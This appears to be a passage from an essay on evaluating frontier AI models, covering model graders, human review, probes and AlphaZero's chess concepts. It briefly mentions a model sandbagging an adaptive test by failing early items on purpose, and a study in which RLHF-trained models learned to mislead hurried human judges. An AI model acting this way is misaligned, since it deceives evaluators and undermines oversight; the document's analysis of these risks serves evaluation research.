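Evaluators could write harder items to separate strong models, but somebody must know the answers or have a reliable way to check them. On METR's scale, somebody must also know how long the tasks take people. With about four human attempts per task, calibrating a 30-hour task requires about 120 hours of skilled work, and a month-long task would require nearly 700. Nguyen and Fithian think it will be difficult to extend the old suite for similar reasons. Evaluators could estimate the times instead, but the top of the scale would then depend on guesses.

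Joining short tasks together takes fewer resources than creating a long task, but it doesn't test the same ability. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A model that solves them all is very reliable at one-hour problems, but it may not be able to solve one that takes a mathematician six months.

Real projects can be much harder than benchmark tasks. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents build a C compiler. Such a task is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, and experts need a long time to judge the work. With only one or two attempts, chance may affect the results more than differences in ability between models do, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend using such projects to find out what a model can do, not to rank models.

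Adaptive testing makes better use of the items evaluators already have. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the examinee's ability and chooses the item that would provide the most information at that level. Suppose a bank has 100 items spread evenly between difficulties −5 and 5, and a model has ability 4.5. About 25 items close to the model's level would provide as much information as the entire bank. But if the hardest item in the bank has difficulty 0, every item the program can choose is far too easy for the model.

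The program also needs a difficulty estimate for each item, which test designers usually derive from earlier examinees' answers. If every earlier model has failed an item, designers can tell that it is hard but not how hard. They also can't tell whether its answer key is correct, since every model would fail both a problem just beyond the best model's ability and a problem with a wrong reference answer. An adaptive test is also easy to sandbag, because a model that deliberately fails the first few items gets easier ones and may never reach the items that would test its real ability.

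Partial credit is most useful when models rarely complete the whole task. A program can assign it in arithmetic by comparing digits, but for a long piece of software or a proof, the test's author has to know which intermediate steps matter and how many marks each should earn. A model that finds a shorter route may skip several of those steps and lose marks. Separate marks for each stage therefore work best when a stage has a result that anyone can check, such as a file the model must obtain before it can continue.

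Reviewers need evidence from outside the answer key to correct it. A strong model's disagreements with the key can show them where to look. In the example with six wrong answers, the perfect model disagrees with the key on exactly those six items, so a reviewer who checked them would find every error. The weaker model disagrees with the key on only four items, and the key is right on all four. Checking those items would reveal no errors in the key, so reviewers should also check some answers on which the model and the key agree. Reviewers must also be able to tell which answer is right. If they can't follow the perfect model's reasoning, they may well leave the wrong answers in place.

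## Graders that cannot tell better work from worse

Many tests have no answer key, so the grader has to work out whether a reply is right. Suppose a model grader can answer 80% of the questions and marks each reply by comparing it with its own answer. The examinee can answer 95% of them and makes its mistakes independently of the grader's. Both get a question right 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.8). If each question has many possible wrong answers, the two will rarely make the same mistake, so the examinee scores about 76%, while a copy of the grader scores 100% despite getting only 80% of the questions right.

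When errors are independent, the grader still ranks examinees correctly, because each extra correct answer raises the expected score. But a stronger model often correctly answers nearly every question that a weaker one does, plus some that the weaker one misses. It then disagrees with the grader mainly where the grader is wrong, and loses a mark each time. The table gives expected scores on yes/no questions, where two wrong answers always match.

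| Examinee's true accuracy | Score if errors are independent | Score if the examinee is right whenever the grader is |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 71% | 95% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the reversal in the last column is general. On yes/no questions, a grader ranks examinees in exactly the wrong order if every examinee answers correctly whenever the grader does. The paper cites earlier research which found that better classifiers mostly do improve on worse ones in this way.

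Real graders usually fall somewhere between the two columns. Llama 3 70B correctly answers 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key to grade ten leading models of mid-2024, the models' ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

A grader that agrees with human experts at a high rate can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with the experts on 85% of replies, the score it gives a model can be up to 15 points too high or too low, and the error can go in opposite directions for different models. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%. This is a worst case, but evaluators can't tell from the agreement rate how close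 they are to it.

### How many human marks a grader can replace

Evaluators can correct a biased grader with a small number of human marks. Suppose a model grader passes 70% of 10,000 replies. Experts mark 200 of those replies and pass 82%, while the grader passes 71% of the same 200. The grader is too harsh by about 11 points, so the corrected estimate is 81%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right answer on average however bad the grader is. But the correction comes from only 200 replies, so having the grader mark another million would not make the correction more precise.

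The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's marks and the true ones. At best, the method is as precise as having

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many human marks. Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader is no more accurate than the examinee, ρ² is at most ½. The grader can then do no more than double the value of the human marks, so an evaluation that needed 1,000 of them still needs at least 500.

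A strong examinee makes few errors, so even an accurate grader's mistakes can outnumber them. If the examinee gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, a grader that is also 95% accurate makes 50 marking mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. The table shows three graders that each make 50 marking mistakes.

| What the grader rejects | Agreement with the true marks | Human marks needed to match 1,000 |
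|---|---|---|
| All 50 wrong replies and 50 good ones | 95% | 526 |
| 25 wrong replies and 25 good ones | 95% | 776 |
| Nothing | 95% | 1,000 |

A grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time and saves no human work. Even the best of the three graders rejects one good reply for every bad one it catches. If a weaker examinee gave 400 wrong replies in 1,000, a grader that caught them all and rejected 50 good ones would be very useful, since nearly 90% of its rejections would be correct.

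The theorem covers yes/no marks, a random sample of replies for the experts to mark, and methods that give unbiased estimates. It also assumes the grader agrees with the true marks at least half the time, but no more often than the examinee is right. Dorner and colleagues are considering tasks where judging a reply is about as hard as producing one. If the grader makes only a fraction ε of the examinee's mistakes, the limit rises from a factor of 2 to 2/ε. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the examinee could save up to three-quarters of the human marks, and one that makes a tenth as many could save up to 95%.

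In the experiments, the possible saving was often well below the limit. On MMLU, the saving from yes/no marks exceeded a factor of two only when the flagship models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B. Using the grader's probability for each answer instead helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

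Evaluators can sometimes reduce error by giving up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses human marks to estimate a plausible range for each of the grader's error rates, then estimates the model's failure rate within those ranges. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all replies alike. Grouping replies by the grader's confidence cut it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human marks, but evaluators could get the same 30% reduction by collecting only about 43% more marks, if the error is inversely proportional to the number of marks.

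*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparing two models is harder than scoring one, because a correction worked out on one model's replies may not fit the other's. Suppose two models each get 60% of questions right, and the grader passes 90% of their correct replies. It passes 30% of the first model's wrong replies but 50% of the second's, because the second's are more persuasive. The first model scores 66% and the second 74%. Evaluators who corrected both scores using the grader's error rates on the first model would still wrongly report that the second was better.

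### Graders with and without the right answer

These limits leave open what a grader does with a question it can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 business and finance questions. Financial professionals wrote the questions and reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 replies as right or wrong.

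Five of the models also served as graders. They graded with no reference answer, with an answer they had written themselves, or with one written by a person. The researchers measured the graders' agreement with the experts using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

When GPT-4o chose the correct reply from a pair using its own answer as the reference, its agreement score (κ) was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had not. Using a correct human answer as the reference instead recovered much of the lost agreement. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with a correct human answer than GPT-4o could without one.

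Graders agreed with the experts less when given a wrong reference than when given none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Evaluators sometimes use a model's answers as references without checking them. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 GPT-4 references supplied with the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

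The graders in that study are now old, and *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found a smaller gap with newer ones. The researchers took answers to 500 hard questions and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each, every one with a different kind of fault, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. A fault might turn a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes all accounts. Models then tried to repair the answers, sometimes with a hint.

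The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash as a grader on pairs of repairs by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Only one repair in each pair fixed the fault. Gemini chose the correct repair 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same fault without a hint, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the hint.

Some faults may be hard both to repair and to notice because they are subtle, so the experiment doesn't show that one weakness causes the other. Either way, the evaluator's grader is least reliable on the questions that are hardest for it.

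Another result in the paper shows that a grader able to recognise a good repair may do so reliably only when it is told about the fault. The researchers used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to decide whether each repair had worked, and told it what the fault was and how to fix it. Its verdicts agreed well with human checks (κ = 0.81). They then showed the same model pairs of Gemini 3 Flash's repairs, one successful and one not, without telling it about the fault. It preferred the successful repair only 54.6% of the time.

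Don-Yehiya and colleagues found even lower accuracy, 34%, on repairs prompted by real users' feedback. That figure is much less reliable, because the verdicts they used as ground truth agreed poorly with human checks on these repairs (κ = 0.24).

### Mistakes that models share

If one grader is unreliable, evaluators can use several and take a majority vote. If each grader is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right about 90% of the time with three graders and about 94% with five. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time no matter how many graders there are.

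Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far models share mistakes. Older measures of this kind record only whether two models are both right or both wrong, so they treat two different wrong answers as agreement. The new measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares the answers themselves and takes account of the probability each model gives to each option. It has the form

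CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would show if their errors were independent. This matters because two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and are always certain of their answers. If their answers were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

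Earlier studies found that models favour their own writing. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues found that model graders also favour examinees whose answers resemble the grader's own, even after accounting for the examinees' capability. Choosing a grader from another company may not solve this problem, because two companies' models can still share many mistakes. The paper also reports that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve. A panel of today's strongest models may therefore add less than a panel of weaker but more varied ones, since an extra grader helps only by noticing something the others miss.

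Replacing the grader is a simple way to see how much a score depends on it. Mahran cites work by Yang and colleagues (2026), who found that a benchmark score can change when evaluators change the grader but not the replies. The size of the effect can vary. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of financial research, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same replies from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The two graders ranked the replies in nearly the same order for factual accuracy on one type of task, with a rank correlation of 0.944. Their rankings for citation quality on another type were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.056. With only one grader, the two scores would have looked equally precise.

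Haiku scored 0.41 for accuracy on one task, while the leading system scored 0.77. The benchmark's designers checked whether GPT-5.2, as grader, had marked Haiku too low. GPT-5.2's accuracy marks were only about 0.04 lower than those from Opus, a second grader, so the choice between them explains little of the gap. The check can't detect a mistake that both graders make.

More detailed instructions also help. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, a marking scheme raised a model grader's correlation with human experts from 0.20 to 0.62, though the grader still gave models' work higher marks than the experts did. Like a reference answer, a marking scheme shows the grader what to look for, and someone who understands the task has to write it.

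### When people are the graders

Corrections of this kind treat human marks as the truth, but people make mistakes too. The experts who marked replies for Krumdick and colleagues had reference answers, and the questions were designed to have clear answers. Even so, all three markers gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the replies. The researchers excluded the 14% on which the markers reached no consensus or mostly answered "not sure". The theorem about human marks applies to people as well. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they are marking, their marks are worth little compared with an expert's.

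Training a model on human approval could make this problem worse, because the model can earn approval by being right or by seeming right. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), on questions about long stories and on programming problems. They trained models with rewards meant to reflect human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programming problems.

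That result now looks weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The study still shows that hurried people can accept many more wrong answers from a model that has become no more accurate, but it is poor evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

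Even with more time and expertise, people can misjudge work whose value depends on what happens later. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write or review research ideas. The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from a language model, and rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested the ideas by assigning them at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

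The reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, whereas the grandmasters in Manheim's thought experiment underrate a program's moves, so graders who can't see what makes work good may be wrong in either direction. The experts in the study judged better when they had experimental results, but each set of results took weeks of work. The ideas came from a 2024 model and covered one field, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of ideas from current models. But evaluators would face the same problem if they relied on reviewers' first impressions of current models' ideas.

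### 722 mathematical manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to TNW, they include a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for a special class of geometric objects. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

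When a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians can check that the formal statement matches the theorem, which takes much less time than checking a long argument. They still have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters, because Lean can't check either.

Given OpenAI's warning, expert readers will have to judge whether the other manuscripts are correct. If two referees each spent 40 hours on every manuscript, 100 manuscripts would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Few people may be qualified to read some of them. Readers will probably start with the famous problems, and an obscure result could go unread for years.

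Another language model could read all the proofs in a day, but this is close to the situation that Dorner and colleagues describe. If the model that wrote the proofs is stronger than the one checking them, the checker's false alarms and missed errors may outnumber the real errors. If the two models are the same or similar, the checker may accept mistakes that it also tends to make. A model can be more useful for pointing a reader to doubtful steps, which leaves the reader much less to check.

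Mathematicians could also estimate the error rate from a sample. If they chose 50 unformalised manuscripts at random, checked them fully and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the unformalised manuscripts were faulty. If they would catch only 70% of faulty manuscripts, the limit would rise to about 8%. The formalised manuscripts are a poor guide to the rest, because a result is easier to formalise when Lean's library already contains the underlying theory.

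### Whether checking is easier than doing

People who are more optimistic about graders reply that checking work is often easier than producing it. Finding the factors of 2⁵⁹ − 1 by hand would take a very long time, but anyone can multiply 179,951 by 3,203,431,780,337 and see that the answer is right. In such cases, a grader can be much weaker than the examinee, and the limit on how many human marks it can save no longer applies. Dorner and colleagues explicitly exclude tasks where judging is much easier than doing, and tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised grader.

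The evidence for this reply is very good where a mechanical check settles the question, as with factors, formal proofs and well-tested programs. It is also good where the grader has a correct reference answer. Even small models graded answers to financial questions well when given a reference answer, but an expert had to work it out beforehand. A reference answer makes it easy to grade a thousand answers to the same question, but it doesn't help with a question that nobody has answered.

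The evidence on finding faults in open-ended work is mixed. When Gemini 3 Flash couldn't have fixed a fault unaided, it still chose the correct repair 72.2% of the time, well above chance, so checking was somewhat easier than doing. But it could compare two versions of the same answer, an advantage evaluators often lack, and the differences showed it where to look. Comparison isn't always enough, since GPT-4o was also comparing pairs when its agreement with experts fell to 0.16. Debate between models, a method for overseeing stronger systems, is meant to make checking easier by having one model point out the other's mistakes.

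Rejecting work can be much easier than approving it. One false step is enough to refute a proof, but a reader who approves it has to be satisfied with every step. If a proof has 200 steps and a careful reader wrongly doubts a sound step 1% of the time, the reader will doubt at least one step in about 87% of correct proofs. A reader who ignores most small doubts will approve more good proofs but also more bad ones. Omissions are even harder to catch, because no step on the page is false and the reader has to know what should be there.

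The reply has the least support for work whose value shows only when somebody uses it. Reading a research proposal is much quicker than carrying it out, but in the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers favoured the wrong ideas when they had only read the proposals. Carrying out the ideas changed the reviewers' minds, but took more than 100 hours per idea, far longer than a language model takes to write one.

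## Abilities mistaken for errors, and concepts people have no words for

A grader can see exactly what a model did and still misjudge it. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a kind of move professionals rarely played because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, couldn't tell whether it was good or bad, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) cites the move as a prominent example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

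As in chess, the rules settled who had won, but the win was evidence about all of AlphaGo's moves together, and a strong player can win despite a bad move. To judge move 37 alone, an evaluator could use strong programs to play out the game from that position many times, starting some games with AlphaGo's move and others with the move a professional would have chosen. If AlphaGo's move raised the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, it would take about 800 games with each move for the difference to reach two standard errors.

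In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move, and AlphaGo answered with several strange-looking moves that really were mistakes. Lee won. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said afterwards that AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 79, but its estimate of its chances of winning had stayed high until about move 87. Anyone who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have misjudged these.

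How a grader should treat a strange move depends on how strong the player is. Suppose a weak program makes 20 bad moves and one brilliant one, all equally strange to the grader. A grader who marks all 21 as mistakes is right 95% of the time. If a later program makes two bad moves and ten brilliant ones that look just as strange, a grader who still marks them all as mistakes is right only 17% of the time. The grader can't tell from the moves alone that this approach has stopped working, because the brilliant moves look as strange as the bad ones.

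### Failures that conceal competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, their underlying ability. A student's performance can exceed their competence if they cheat, or fall short of it if they panic. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Chaz Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to comparisons of people and machines.

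*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. Defining it as a kind of knowledge would invite an argument about whether machines know anything. Competence in this sense is close to capability, but more demanding. A program that looked up every answer in a huge table would be capable of passing the test, but Millière and Rathkopf wouldn't call it competent, because it couldn't handle a question missing from the table.

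Millière and Rathkopf argue that when a language model does well, researchers usually ask whether it has the ability or has found a shortcut, but they seldom ask whether something else got in the way when it does badly. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight. It is one of two forms of what they call anthropocentric bias, which means holding models to human standards without a good reason.

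One example concerns grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets carries are heavy", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns and another verb come between them. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences without any introduction to the task. Andrew Lampinen repeated the comparison in 2023, adding a few examples to the models' prompts to match the help people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

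Evaluators can also make a task harder by the way they ask for the answer. Hu and Frank tested whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". When they asked a model which sentence was better, it had to understand a question about grammar and reply with a number. They avoided both demands by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, and the results were different and often better. So a model may use grammar correctly without being good at answering questions about it.

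Sometimes a model needs more computation to show an ability. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers, without writing anything down. One question described someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the "____" were too big, and asked what belonged in the blank. After a few rounds of refinement the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". An evaluator who stopped after the first few rounds would have concluded that the model couldn't work out what the sentence meant.

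Competing processes inside a model can also hide an ability. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A network could develop a general method for these problems and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the method. Its scores on new problems improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

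The mirror test, which checks whether animals recognise themselves, has a similar difficulty. An animal that ignores a mark on its body may not recognise its reflection, or it may not care about the mark.

A determined defender of a model could explain away any failure this way, and a dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to decide when the explanation is fair. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does mno change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly unless they could run a program.

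The failure counts against the models only if keeping count is part of reasoning by analogy; if it is a separate skill, the test has measured the wrong thing. Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking whether the failure comes from the processes that produce the right answer on ordinary puzzles. If it does, the model lacks the ability; otherwise, the failure may be incidental. An evaluator usually can't identify the cause from the answers alone.

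### Different methods, and successes that mean little

The other bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model that succeeds at a problem isn't really competent if it solves it differently from people. They compare a network that has learned a general but non-human method of addition with one that has memorised a list of sums. Only the first can add, even if both get full marks on the same test. New problems should show the difference. There are about 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so a model that adds randomly chosen pairs correctly is unlikely to have memorised them.

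Evaluators may also mistakenly assume that a machine needs whatever people seem to use to solve a task, when there may be other ways to solve it. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reexamined earlier suggestions that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. They found that feedback might not be necessary.

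The opposite error is to see a human-like ability behind a result that has a simpler cause. Millière and Rathkopf call this perhaps the more irresponsible of the two errors, and they think anthropocentric bias comes partly from a reasonable wish to avoid it. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 80 questions on a 100-question test and can work out a quarter of the others. It will score 85 on that test, but only about 25 on 100 new questions of the same kind. An evaluator who has only the first score will expect the model to do far more than it can, and may give it work it will get wrong.

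This mistake is especially easy to make with exams designed for humans. A person who passes a law exam can usually read a contract and explain it to a client, because people who learn one of these skills tend to learn the others. A model's skills may not go together in the same way. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, list the use of benchmarks meant for humans among five human-centred assumptions in research on language models. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that terms attributing human traits to these models were common and becoming more so. They accept that such assumptions are often useful, but argue that relying on them may keep researchers from trying other approaches.

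Evaluators who treat human ability as the model for all ability can make both errors. They may credit a machine with skills it lacks, because a person with the same exam result would have them, and they may miss skills it has, because no person would show them that way.

Matching the conditions, as Lampinen did, corrects for an unfair test, but the examples added to the prompt might supply the ability instead of revealing it. Evaluators can check this by giving the same examples to a weaker model known to lack the ability. If it also passes, the examples may have given the answer away. If only the stronger model improves, it probably already had some of the ability. New problems protect against memorised answers, provided they don't add a difficulty of their own, as the shuffled alphabet may have done.

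### What a probe can and can't rule out

Since behaviour can mislead in both directions, researchers also look inside models. A probe is used to test whether some piece of information can be recovered from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. To find out whether a model detects flawed reasoning, researchers could give it hundreds of valid and flawed solutions, record the activations, and train a simple classifier to use them to separate the valid solutions from the flawed ones. If the classifier works on new solutions, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups.

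Mahran warns that a probe may merge states that differ. To state this exactly, let φ(s) be the model's internal representation of an input s, and let p be the probe. If p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, φ(s₁) and φ(s₂) must differ too, because a probe can't give two results for one representation. But different representations can give the same result, so identical results prove that the representations are the same only if the probe never merges different ones.

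A linear probe can miss information that a model represents. For example, a model might record whether a solution is valid in two numbers, each either 1 or −1, that are equal when the reasoning is valid and opposite when it is flawed. A linear probe classifies the solution as valid if a weighted sum of the numbers passes a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold gets all four combinations right, but a probe that multiplied the numbers would. Researchers who used a linear probe might therefore conclude that the model represents validity poorly, when the problem is their choice of probe.

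They could avoid this by comparing the complete activations without a classifier. If two inputs produce exactly the same activations in one part of the network, that part has lost the difference between them. But two different texts will nearly always produce different activations somewhere, if only because their wording differs. So this comparison will rarely show that information is missing, and it doesn't show whether a difference has anything to do with the reasoning. The researchers also have to cover the whole network, since information missing from one part may reach the reply by another route, such as direct copying.

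Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers can sometimes read a feature from a network even though it contributes little to what the network does. For example, a model could represent the flaw in a solution but never use that information in its reply. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the reply changes.

Somebody also has to think of a concept, such as validity, before training a probe to detect it. Sparse autoencoders, which Bohacek and colleagues used to look for gaps in benchmarks, depend less on this because they pick out features without anyone specifying them in advance. But the people who build an autoencoder decide how many features it will have. Two autoencoders in that study had more than 16,000 and more than 45,000 features, respectively.

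In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders captured information that smaller ones had missed, so a small autoencoder's dictionary of features is incomplete. They also found that features could be broken down further. One that responded to Einstein divided into parts related to scientists, fame and Germany. There may be no single correct list of a model's concepts, and a feature missing from one dictionary might appear in a larger one, or as a combination of several others.

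The features also need labels, which a language model usually writes after looking at texts in which the feature is active. The label may be accurate if people have a word for what those texts share, but otherwise the model will probably choose the nearest familiar phrase. Researchers who read the list of labels can therefore miss an unfamiliar concept that the autoencoder found.

### Looking for chess concepts that people lack

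Chess gives researchers a better chance of noticing such a concept, because people have studied the game for centuries and programs play it better than they do. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal representations and found many strong correspondences, although the program had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers, looked for concepts that people didn't have and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

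AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. Schut and colleagues started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger had an expected score of about 61% against the weaker. These positions are likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

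For each position, the researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with inferior sequences that its search had also considered. At every step they recorded the network's activations as a list of numbers, z. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, and measured its presence by v · z, the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. Then they solved this problem:

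minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred sequence, z⁻ comes from an inferior one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the preferred sequence has to score higher by some margin. Minimising ‖v‖₁ pushes most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

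As a small example, suppose the activations are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred sequence and (1, 5, 3) in the inferior one. The weights (1, 0, 0) score the preferred sequence higher, at 2 versus 1. The weights (0, 0, −1) also score it higher, at −1 versus −3. Real problems include many steps and several inferior sequences, and each comparison rules out some of the remaining weights.

The researchers chose which layers of the network to search by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They measured how many independent directions the network's activations covered for each set. In layer 19, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the human ones, so variety doesn't explain the difference. The evidence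 is still indirect, because an extra direction in AlphaZero's activations needn't correspond to an idea that a chess player could use.

### Filtering the concepts

Many of the vectors described familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected other positions in which the same vector separated good sequences from bad, and called these prototypes. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

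The researchers trained students to imitate the final version of AlphaZero on some prototypes and tested them on others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again supplying the best moves. Students learned more from the prototypes. For some concepts, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved students as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of the original training had improved AlphaZero. Training on prototypes also improved the students' choices in random positions, so some of what they learned must have been useful beyond the concept itself.

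To test for novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct each concept vector from directions found in human games, and then from the same number of directions found in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score was the reconstruction error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a lower error for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 initial concepts would survive both filters.

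This score measures novelty relative to a collection of games. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent or too hard to calculate in the time available. The idea would then score as new even though people already knew it.

### What four grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters in the study were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

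| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, scored the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack, and retreated it to the same square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The extra move looks wasted, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. This let White give up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop and still come out better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and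 two of four afterwards. A grandmaster described another of AlphaZero's plans for the same concept as useful but "not natural".

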